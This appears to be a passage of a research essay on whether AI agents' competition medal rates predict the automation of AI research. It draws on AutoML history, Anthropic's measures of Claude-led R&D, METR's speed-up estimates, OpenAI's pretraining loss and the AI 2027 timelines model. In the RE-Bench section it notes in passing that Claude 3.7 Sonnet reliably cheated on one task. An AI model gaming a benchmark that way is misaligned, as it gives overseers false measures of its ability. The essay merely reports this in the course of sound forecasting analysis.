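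The comparison with medallists probably exaggerates the agents' novelty. The human notebooks were written after the contests closed, when their writers could read everyone else's solutions, so they resemble earlier work. They also all reached medal level, while the agents' average includes failures, and bad ideas are often unusual because people avoid them. A better comparison would use only the agents' medal-winning runs. GPT-5's ratings correlated fairly strongly with human judgements (0.73), but the researchers checked this for P-creativity, not for the comparison with human notebooks.

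Two other results seem to conflict with this study. In *MLS-Bench*, experts found that agents mostly recombined parts of the baselines they had seen and rarely produced truly new components. The experts may just have applied a stricter standard, because a method that is unusual among Kaggle notebooks can be well known to researchers. Zou and colleagues found that agents which tried more varied programs did better on five of their eight tasks, although they accepted fairly weak statistical evidence for some of these. Variety may help more on FML-bench, where the baselines are old, than in Kaggle contests, where thousands of people have already tried the obvious improvements.

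On balance, current agents can produce unfamiliar ideas but often fail to recognise which are worth pursuing. A leaderboard can partly hide this weakness, because an agent that tries enough ideas can keep whichever scores best.

### Choosing experiments when each one is expensive

Researchers can't practically try every idea when a single experiment requires training a large model. They usually test ideas on small models first and run the full-size experiment only for the most promising, knowing that some methods help small models but not large ones.

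Lyu and colleagues tested whether agents can plan this way. In their standard tasks on training language models, an agent gets three full runs with a model of 345 million parameters. In the new version, it can use the computing power for the first two runs however it likes, on up to 20 tests with models as small as 51 million parameters. The computing power a run needs is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text, so with the same amount of text per run, two large runs use about as much as 13 of the smallest ones.

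Of the five models tested, only GPT-5.4 did better with this freedom than before, although the freedom should have been an advantage, since an agent could still choose two full runs. GPT-5.4 used little of its budget, while Claude Opus 4.6 used much of its own and did worse. The experiment tests a decision that Kaggle contests rarely require, but it covered only five tasks, so the result may not generalize.

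RE-Bench, which the evaluation organisation METR published in 2024, compares AI agents with human experts at several time budgets. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. According to Zhang and colleagues, six of RE-Bench's seven tasks relate to language modelling, so the benchmark is fairly close to an AI company's work.

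The agents in those tests are now two years old, but more recent ones can show a similar pattern. Brilliantov and colleagues found in October 2026 that agents on MLE-bench improved quickly in the first few hours and levelled off after about five to ten hours, with later gains coming mostly as occasional jumps. The agents may run out of good ideas, or they may get close to the best score the data allow. A Kaggle contest can't easily separate these explanations, because scores level off in both cases.

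The July 2026 study *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* removed the metric as well. It gave leading AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to the NeurIPS conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training. The papers' original authors graded the results. The agents completed all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

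This is the most direct test of the step from engineering to research, since the same agents succeeded at engineering and failed at research within a single project, but it is very small. The graders had each spent months on their own answer and might have undervalued a different approach. Even this test gave the agents a question that an experienced researcher had judged worth asking, so it did not reach the top rung of the ladder.

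Leaderboards for research may not help much with this problem. ResearchClawBench compares agents' work with human reference papers. *Chinese AI agent outperforms Anthropic's Claude Code in autonomous research* (Bela, 2026) reports that Zhejiang University's Qiushi Engine ranked first on the benchmark on 21 July, but that the system can't yet reliably make new discoveries.

### Research that already has a scoreboard

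These results matter less if AI companies can make most of their progress on problems that already have a clear metric. One such metric is pretraining loss, which measures how well a language model predicts unseen text. It is a single number that anyone can compute automatically, and a lower loss usually means a more capable model. The time needed to reach a given loss and the speed of a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, are equally clear metrics.

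Improving any of these is much like entering a Kaggle contest. In an "autoresearch" loop, an agent changes a training program, runs it, keeps the change if the loss falls, and repeats. Weco's Aiden worked in a similar way in Parameter Golf and set seven records. The benchmarks that Lyu and colleagues list include AutoResearch, which scores a language model's training by its loss on unseen text, and KernelBench, which has 250 problems on writing kernels that run faster than those in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library.

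Progress on such a scoreboard can also carry over to much larger models. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Keller Jordan started in 2024, competitors try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. They reduced the time from 45 minutes to under three. Jordan's optimizer Muon came out of the contest, and the Chinese company Moonshot later used a version of it to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. Humans developed Muon, but they did so by working on a narrow, fixed metric.

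Proponents of rapid automation argue that an agent doesn't need good judgement about ideas if it can test thousands of them quickly and with little compute, and that each gain in training speed makes the next experiment quicker to run. A clear metric can also serve as a reward for training agents, as Du and colleagues showed with Kaggle contests. On this view, less work may remain open-ended over time, since people can turn a vague problem into a scored one by writing a good test for it. They need to write the test only once, and agents can then work on the problem indefinitely.

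AI's results in mathematics strengthen this argument. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859. A month earlier, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

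This would be strong evidence that AI systems can do more than recombine known methods. It would also suggest that they don't need a leaderboard to show that a solution exists, since the Riemann hypothesis had no known solution and might have been false.

But mathematics still had two of the things that an organiser supplies. People had stated the questions precisely long before, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. That check takes little compute and gives the same answer every time. Machine learning experiments are much harder to judge. A small improvement may be due to chance, and the only conclusive test of whether a method works at full scale may be to train a full-size model, which is too expensive to do thousands of times.

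Substituting a test that takes less compute for that one can mislead the search. When Lyu and colleagues let an evolutionary search work on two of a task's three settings, its scores on those two stayed level or rose while its score on the hidden third setting fell. Training a model directly on the same kind of feedback had the same effect. A company that ran autoresearch loops only on small models could collect many improvements that don't work on large ones.

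The metric, pretraining loss, also doesn't measure qualities such as a model's honesty or usefulness. Even Aiden relied on other people for almost all of its ideas. Agents could still speed up such work enormously, but the supply of ideas might then limit progress.

### The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, whose results are easy to check, and its performance on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will adapt more slowly and so determine how fast AI changes the world.

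There is good evidence of a gap between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, but weaker evidence that it is growing. Performance on verifiable tasks has certainly risen fast, as the results in mathematics and programming show. Showing that open-ended performance is falling further behind would require repeated measurements made in the same way, and the July study is a single measurement on two papers. Newer models do better on benchmarks between these extremes, such as NatureBench. Even if the gap is widening, both kinds of performance could be improving, which would bring automation closer.

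Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter, because each side can explain away results that go against it. For example, someone who expects rapid automation can blame an agent's failure on poor tools that developers will soon fix. Both sides can best prevent this by saying in advance what they expect from a particular test.

Repeating the July study would be a good start. Researchers could give each new generation of models the questions from a fresh set of unpublished papers, and ask the papers' authors to grade the agents' work and human researchers' attempts without knowing which is which. Competition results would be a useful guide to research ability if agents' grades rose along with their medal rates, but not if medal rates approached their ceiling over several generations while the grades barely moved.

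Another experiment could show which part of the organiser's work matters most. Researchers could take a contest that has just closed and give an agent everything the organiser supplied, then withhold the metric, then the prepared data as well, and finally give it only the host's original practical problem. They would score every version on the original hidden test. A large drop in score at one step would identify what agents can't yet supply themselves, and repeating the experiment each year would show whether the drop was shrinking.

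AI companies could also publish what share of the improvements that agents find on small models still help at full scale. A high and stable share would support the view that automatic search can drive AI progress. If the share fell as agents made more discoveries, a growing portion of those discoveries would be quirks of small models.

The two sides also disagree about how much research has a clear metric. If that work made up 80% of the total and agents did all of it instantly, research would go five times faster by Amdahl's law, and at 95% it would go 20 times faster. Laboratories' estimates of how much research AI now leads are relevant, but they don't usually separate work with a clear metric from open-ended work.

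The selection of papers for *NatureBench* gives a rough figure for other sciences. Of about 2,500 research articles, about 200, or 8%, had a suitable machine learning task, an automatic metric and complete public data. Many of the rest failed for reasons unrelated to open-endedness, such as a need for laboratory work or very large datasets, and the share in AI research is surely much higher. A similar count of the projects at an AI company would be more informative. It should be repeated over time, because researchers may move to new problems that nobody yet knows how to score if agents take over the scored work.

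## Whether high rankings have come before automated research

Automated systems have risen in competition rankings twice, and these two periods are the only historical test of whether high rankings come before automated research. From 2015 to 2020, AutoML software went from beating two-thirds of human teams to beating 99% of them in some contests, yet people still did almost all AI research. Since 2024, language-model agents have risen similarly, and at least one AI company now reports that AI leads a substantial part of its research.

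### AutoML's rankings, 2015 to 2020

Max Kanter and Kalyan Veeramachaneni at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the Data Science Machine to automate feature engineering, which means turning raw data into quantities that help a model predict. MIT News gives the example of a database of sales promotion dates and weekly profits. The useful quantities may be the length of each promotion and the average profit during it, which a person normally has to think of calculating. The Data Science Machine found such quantities by itself. IEEE Spectrum's *Artificial Intelligence Outperforms Human Data Scientists* explains that the machine then selected the most relevant ones and chose and tuned a model.

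The researchers tested it on three contests, and its predictions were 94%, 96% and 87% as accurate as the winners'. GovInsider reports that it needed two to 12 hours for work that typically took teams months. Kanter called it "a natural complement to human intelligence".

*An End-to-End AutoML Solution for Tabular Data at KaggleDays* (Lu, 2019) describes an AutoML system that Google entered in a live contest in San Francisco in 2019. Teams predicted manufacturing defects from data on the materials and test results of car parts. Google's system searched for useful features, model designs and settings, tested the most promising models more carefully and combined the best of them. It led for most of the day and finished a close second in a field that included many Kaggle Grandmasters.

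Google's staff spent most of that day watching jobs run. The final solution ran for an hour on 2,500 CPUs, using 2,500 CPU-hours, while a single 16-CPU machine would have provided only 136 over the whole contest. The winners, Erkut Aykutlug and Mark Peng, designed their features by hand. Kaggle's later analysis suggested that combining their model with Google's would have performed better than either alone.

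Google also reported that its AutoML tools beat more than 90% of each day's submissions throughout a longer, four-week competition (BigDATAwire, *Google Adds AutoML to Kaggle*, 2019).

*AutoGluon-Tabular* (Erickson, Mueller and colleagues, 2020) presented an open-source tool that needs only one line of Python to train on an unprocessed table. The tool trains many models and stacks them in layers, as NVIDIA's winning Kaggle entry of March 2026 did, rather than looking for the single best one. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, told readers that even with no machine learning experience, they could use AutoGluon to score in the top 1% of a contest. By Kaggle's thresholds, the top 1% earns at least a silver medal in a contest of any size.

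| System | Task | Time | Result | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Science Machine, 2015 | Predictions from databases, three contests | 2 to 12 hours | Ahead of 615 of 906 teams | Chose the contests |
| Google AutoML, 2019 | Predicting defects from tabular data | 1 hour of computing in an 8.5-hour contest | 2nd of 74 teams | Monitored the jobs |
| AutoGluon, 2020 | Predictions from tabular data, two contests | 4 hours of training | Ahead of 99% of participants | Wrote a few lines of code |

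### Why those rankings were a false signal

In the five years to March 2020, when AutoGluon appeared, the best reported standing rose from ahead of 68% of teams to ahead of 99%, or from 0.75 to 4.60 in log-odds. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude still led less than 1% of the company's AI R&D in February 2026, almost six years later. A forecaster who looked only at rankings in March 2020 could have wrongly concluded that automation was close.

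Contamination and unfair comparisons don't explain this error, because KaggleDays was a live contest against strong opponents. Google's result was good evidence that its software could build models for tabular data about as well as experts, which turned out to be true, but it was not evidence of anything much wider.

We would normally infer more from a rank like that because we are used to human competitors. A person who finishes in the top 1% of a Kaggle contest can usually write programs, find bugs and design experiments, since people need those skills to get there. AutoGluon reached the same rank without them because its developers had already written the models and the procedure for combining them. It could not read the contest's description, write a program for an unfamiliar kind of data or work out why an experiment had crashed. Erickson and colleagues tested it on 50 tasks, all of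 which involved predicting a category or a number from a table.

AutoML also automated work that takes a fairly small part of an AI researcher's time. If choosing and tuning models takes 10% of the time spent on a project, then by Amdahl's law, making this work instantaneous would speed up the project by only 11%.

Some AutoML methods contributed to AI research. Lu mentions NasNet and AmoebaNet, image-recognition networks that Google found through automated searches. People still decided which building blocks the searches could combine and how to score the results, so this was near the low end of what "automation" covers. A forecaster would have been right to take the AutoML rankings as a sign of better tools for researchers.

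AutoML's contest results were of little use for predicting when AI would begin to lead research, even if they are counted as an early signal instead of a false one, because they came six years or more beforehand. The later automation also came from language models, a different technology that would probably have developed in much the same way if nobody had entered AutoML in a contest.

### How Anthropic measures AI's share of its research

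AI companies published very little about their own automation until 2026, so forecasters could not compare this automation with medal rates. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented data on how much AI R&D the company's AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

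IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic estimated the first of these. The company took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of work and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model rated the result on a scale from AL0 to AL5 that the research group Epoch AI had proposed.

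The scale resembles the levels used for self-driving cars. At the lowest level, AI takes no part. As the levels rise, it assists, then collaborates, then leads. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise, and at AL5 it works with no human involvement.

On this scale, Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D in February 2026 and about 26% in August. In August it led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

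This is a remarkable rise for six months, although Anthropic's way of counting probably makes it look more sudden than it was. A task counts towards the 26% only once people supervise the work instead of sharing it. If Claude was already collaborating on most tasks in February, a moderate improvement could have moved many of them past that threshold at about the same time. Claude also produces the ratings, and it may overstate or understate its own contribution. A constant bias would affect the trend less than the level, but the bias could change if newer versions of Claude describe their work differently. Independent raters could check a sample of tasks from both months, and Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access to data of this kind.

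The share also depends on what Anthropic chooses to delegate. The company says it would expect its numbers to shift if AI developers coordinated to slow down, so a fall in the share would not necessarily mean that Claude had become less capable.

### Code, judgement and working hours

Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude was already writing 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By September the share was over 90%, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which draws on a securities filing. Infobae also reports that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

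These figures are weak evidence of how fast research is moving, as a post by Thomas Kwa and its readers' comments help to show. Suppose that coding takes half of a researcher's time and that every project needs a fixed amount of code. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could complete only twice as many projects, and so would produce only twice as much code. A 45-fold increase is possible only if people now write much more code for each project or take on work that was not worth coding before, so most of the extra code doesn't represent extra research.

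The Next Web also reports an experiment on judgement, which is much closer to what competitions leave out. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Much of research is choosing good next steps, so this would be a better leading indicator than a medal rate if Anthropic kept measuring it the same way. But people are more likely to choose badly at difficult moments, so Claude might compare less well with them at ordinary ones.

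Staffing data, which Toner and colleagues classed as a trailing indicator, have also started to change. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. By August, agents working interactively with employees logged six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can achieve, which is roughly what we would expect from Amdahl's law.

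### METR's estimate of the speed-up

If AI is doing more research, AI should be improving faster. METR looked for this effect in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that combines results on many benchmarks. METR estimates that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

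METR thinks AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this very uncertain. If that figure is right, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Outsiders can't properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up on messier work is unknown.

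If Claude instantly did the 26% of tasks it leads and had no effect on the rest, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1/0.74, or 1.35 times. METR's estimate is higher. This comparison is rough, because shares of tasks aren't shares of time and faster research doesn't translate exactly into faster growth of an index. But it suggests that much of the benefit comes from work that Claude shares with people, which the 26% excludes. A forecaster who waits for AI to lead most research may therefore miss a large acceleration that happens earlier.

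In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist questions whether AI caused the speed-up. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to have been the reason. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. So the acceleration that METR measured might be the effect of reasoning training, which Anthropic adopted later. METR says that factors other than AI probably influenced progress in late 2025. The two explanations lead to different forecasts for 2027, because the benefit of adopting a new training method should level off, while the benefit of AI assistance should keep growing as the models improve.

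METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports also suggest a real change during 2026. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6, from February, posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated R&D. It thought Anthropic's staff survey was weak evidence for this, but that other evidence indicated the model was incapable of R&D in key domains. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated R&D.

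### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which is a more direct measure of what its research has produced. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, and the loss on a text of *n* tokens, also called log-perplexity, is

loss = −(1/*n*) Σ ln P(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability that the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

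Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's data at METR. The data cover the loss of 13 models on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines with a break between them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

There is a more ordinary explanation for OpenAI's progress around February 2026 than that AI had begun to automate its research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, people did most of the work, and the loss fell quickly because OpenAI applied all of that work within a few months and had plenty of unused computing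 power. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, which seems right. Pachocki also places the possible avalanche of pretraining advances in the future, as soon as 2027.

The measurements may also be imperfect. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, which can affect the loss per token, and that the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, though the post expresses doubt about this.

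Pretraining loss also leaves out everything a model learns later, especially through reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capabilities. Their best medal rates also differ (8.6% and 31.6%), although part of that gap comes from the scaffold.

Medal rates and pretraining loss have improved at quite different times. The MLE-bench record climbed from 17% to at least 61% between October 2024 and February 2026, while OpenAI's loss hardly changed. Since then, the loss has fallen quickly and the medal record has risen more slowly. This is not a controlled comparison, because the record includes models from several companies and the loss covers only OpenAI's. Still, a forecaster could not have used one series to predict the other without knowing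 which part of training was about to improve. Kaplan (2026) has since published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so forecasters can now make the comparison for a second company.

### Comparing the dates

The table puts the MLE-bench record next to the companies' own measures.

| Date | MLE-bench | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Record passes 20% | |
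| November 2025 | Record at 48.4% | Claude matches a researcher's next step 51% of the time |
| December 2025 | Record passes 50% | |
| February 2026 | Record passes 75% with entries marked for label leaks, 61.3% without them | Claude leads under 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D; OpenAI's loss starts to fall faster |
| April 2026 | Leaderboard pauses | Claude matches a researcher's next step 64% of the time |
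| June 2026 | | Anthropic reports that Claude writes 80% of its code |
| August 2026 | *Praxist* reports 80.0% | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D |
| September 2026 | | Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code |

The medal rate rose first, as we would expect from a leading indicator. Agents were already winning medals in more than half of the contests in December 2025. Two months later, Anthropic estimated that Claude led less than 1% of its AI R&D.

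The length of the lead is much less clear. The 26% research share came 15 months after the 20% mark and eight months after the 50% mark. It came six months after the 75% mark if Disarray counts, but in the same month if the first acceptable score is *Praxist*'s in August. If that score is also rejected because it is the best of many attempts, the first acceptable one is *Pro² Agent*'s 76.0% in November, three months after the 26% research share. The 20% date is also unreliable, because a good agent could probably have passed 20% during the months without new entries.

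The sizes of the changes don't match either. Between February and August 2026, Claude's share of research rose by at least 3.5 in log-odds. The best medal rate without the marked entries rose by only 0.4 or 0.9, depending on whether August's figure is *ScienceFlow*'s 70.2% or *Praxist*'s 80.0%. The rise in medal rates was therefore fairly unremarkable in the period when research automation apparently rose sharply. A forecaster who watched only MLE-bench would have had some warning that agents were becoming capable, but no sign that research automation would increase so much in these six months.

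The two columns also do not cover the same systems. Models from Google and DeepSeek set several of the medal records, while the research shares are only for Claude. Anthropic may have been using stronger, unreleased models that outsiders could not yet enter in MLE-bench.

### Better models as a common cause

Medal rates may have risen before research automation simply because both depend on how good the models are and medals are easier to win. Suppose a model has a single general ability, and its chance of success at any task is given by

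log-odds(success) = 0.2 × (ability − difficulty)

Suppose also that a school-level exam has a difficulty of 5, a Kaggle medal 15 and a research task 30. The table shows what happens as ability rises.

| Ability | Exam | Kaggle medals | Research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 27% | 2% |
| 20 | 95% | 73% | 12% |
| 30 | 99% | 95% | 50% |

Medals come before research in this example but have no effect on it. The exam comes even earlier, as would any other test easier than research. The earlier rise in medal rates is therefore no reason to prefer them to the many other benchmarks that also rose before research.

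Real benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI calculates its index from 59 benchmarks, on subjects including mathematics, chess puzzles and programming. It lists o3 at 147 (April 2025), GPT-5.2 Pro at 155 (December 2025) and GPT-5.3 Codex at 156 (February 2026). The MLE-bench record passed its three marks over the same months. (The 149 that Lorica gives for o3 probably comes from another version of the index.) An index like this assumes that one underlying ability explains most of the scores, so it can't be used to prove that assumption.

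Benchmarks don't always improve together. Epoch AI examined four measures of general progress and found that three sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, which did not speed up, was based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models must solve unusual machine learning problems in only five attempts and without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on this kind of setting. If so, benchmarks agree partly because developers train for similar tests, and models may improve more slowly at unfamiliar machine learning work.

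An indicator can help predict an event without causing it if both have a common cause. A falling barometer helps predict storms because falling air pressure reliably comes with bad weather. Medal rates could work the same way if the gap in difficulty between winning medals and doing research stayed about the same. This link can fail, as it did with AutoML, when developers improved one narrow skill and rankings rose without a gain in general ability.

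The more serious problem is that medal rates may add no information beyond a general index. A forecaster could test this by checking whether, among models with similar index scores, those with higher medal rates went on to lead more research. Nobody can run this test yet, because Anthropic has published the share of research led by models at only two dates and has not broken it down by model. The limited evidence from research benchmarks isn't encouraging, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a very high medal rate but a low score on NatureBench.

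Research automation may also be starting to raise medal rates. If AI now helps to build better models, as METR believes, those models will win more medals, so medal rates in 2027 will partly result from the automation they are supposed to predict.

### What two periods can and cannot establish

The AutoML years are a clear counterexample to the claim that high rankings always mean research automation is near, so the claim is false even if later high rankings do come shortly before automation.

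Two cases are too few to estimate how often the signal works. One success in two gives a rate of 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 99%. Automation of research has never begun without high competition rankings first, but this is weak evidence because it has begun only once. The milestones were also chosen after the event, and a different medal rate, such as 10% or 90%, would have given a different lead time.

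The differences between the periods are probably more useful than the count.

| | AutoML, 2015 to 2020 | Agents, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system can do | Build models for tabular data | Read instructions, write and run code, and fix errors in many kinds of work |
| Why rankings rose | Better software for that one task | Mostly better general models, with help from scaffolds and computing power |
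| Progress elsewhere | Little | Rapid progress on most benchmarks |
| Use in AI research | Some help with designing and tuning models | Part of over 90% of the AI R&D at Anthropic |

A forecaster in 2020 could have avoided the mistake by asking whether AutoGluon was also getting better at anything other than tabular prediction. The same question applies to current medal rates, which come partly from general ability and partly from methods more like AutoML, such as training on converted Kaggle contests and searching through thousands of attempts. If medal rates keep rising mainly because of those methods, they could again be a poor predictor of automated research.

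Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that METR's direct assessment had shown AI to be much better at AI research than he had realised, and that full automation now looked closer. MLE-bench scores had been public for two years by then. This is only one person's reaction, but it suggests that medal rates had not given informed observers a clear warning. Davidson was less sure that full automation would lead to ever faster progress, since experiments might still run short of computing power. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

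The current period isn't over, so it may be too early to count it as a success. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, and did none of it with full autonomy. If that share levelled off at 40% for several years, the medal rates of 2025 would have preceded a large change in how people do research, but not its automation. Other AI companies could help by regularly publishing the same measure, with raters who don't work for them. The companies' results wouldn't be independent of each other, because all their models improved during the same years, but they would show whether automation follows a rise in medal rates after a similar interval at each company.

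## Turning competition results into a forecast

Extrapolating from past medal rates predicts when AI systems will reach a given medal rate. Forecasting when research will be automated also requires estimating how much harder research is than the benchmark and how quickly AI systems will close that gap. The best-known attempt supports *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems automate coding and then become far more capable than people, all during 2027.

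### Benchmarks and gaps

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) tries to predict when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder". A company meets the definition if it can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 agents for every human research engineer it employs, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition doesn't include proposing and prioritising experiments, so people might still have research to do after the forecast date.

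Lifland and Jurkovic's "benchmarks-and-gaps" model starts with RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. They used five of its seven tasks, dropping one that agents could pass by luck and one on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best agent in early 2025 scored about 0.6. They counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, higher than about 95% of human attempts.

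To find when agents would reach 1.5, they fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the record score at each date:

score = *L* / (1 + e<sup>−*k*(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>)

Here *t* is the date, *L* is the highest achievable score, *k* sets how steep the curve is and *t*<sub>0</sub> is its midpoint. The curve has the same shape as a straight line in log-odds, but its ceiling is *L* instead of 100%. Nobody knows *L* for RE-Bench, so the forecast used a normal distribution for it, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The curve reached 1.5 sometime in 2026, and changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved that date by about half a year.

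The second step is to list what an agent that saturates RE-Bench still could not do and estimate how long each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. The table shows median estimates, in months, from Lifland, Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch.

| Gap | What agents must learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish projects that take people about a month, 80% of the time | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
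| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without supplied tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Work on the AI company's own projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Do all this with 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
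| Anything else | Close gaps that nobody has thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums understate the typical total because most of the estimates have a long tail. For example, Lifland's 80% range for the feedback gap is 0.8 to 45 months. The model's lognormal distribution gives that range a median of 6 months but a mean of about 21.

The last step converts months of progress at the 2024 pace into calendar time. The simulation shortens this time because AI speeds up research along the way. It also adds delays, such as slow adoption, and accounts for companies having better models than the public does. The median forecasts were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

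The benchmark contributes little to these dates. It sets the starting point, which the curve put about a year away, and the gaps then add roughly three to six years at the 2024 pace. Jurkovic's and FutureSearch's estimates of the gaps differ by 42 months, while the disputed choice of which MLE-bench entries to exclude for label leaks moves the date of a 90% medal rate by nine months. A forecaster who replaced RE-Bench with MLE-bench would still have to estimate the gaps, and they would probably be larger, since RE-Bench's tasks are closer to an AI company's work.

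Critics have objected that people are bad at listing in advance what a job requires, so new gaps turn up after the known ones close. For example, many people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. One reply is that earlier benchmarks, unlike RE-Bench, were obviously far from real work. This reply has some merit, but it doesn't establish how large the "anything else" row should be.

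The feedback gap matters most for competitions because they always supply a score. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated it partly from how much agents' RE-Bench results fall when the agents can't make several attempts and keep the best. But an agent with only one attempt still has a stated goal and a metric. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a more open-ended research task and saw it make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. A fall in RE-Bench scores would not reflect that weakness, so the three- and six-month estimates of the gap look too short.

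### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the main rival to benchmark scores as an input. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. The usual version is the 50% horizon. METR tries each agent on more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve of roughly this form:

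log-odds(success) = *b* × (log *h* − log *t*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the log-odds are 0, so the agent succeeds half the time.

Unlike a medal rate, the time horizon has no upper limit, and an hour of work means much the same thing from one year to the next. Toner and colleagues think full automation would probably require AI systems to reliably complete tasks that take several months. They call METR's fairly steady trend unusually helpful for medium-term forecasts.

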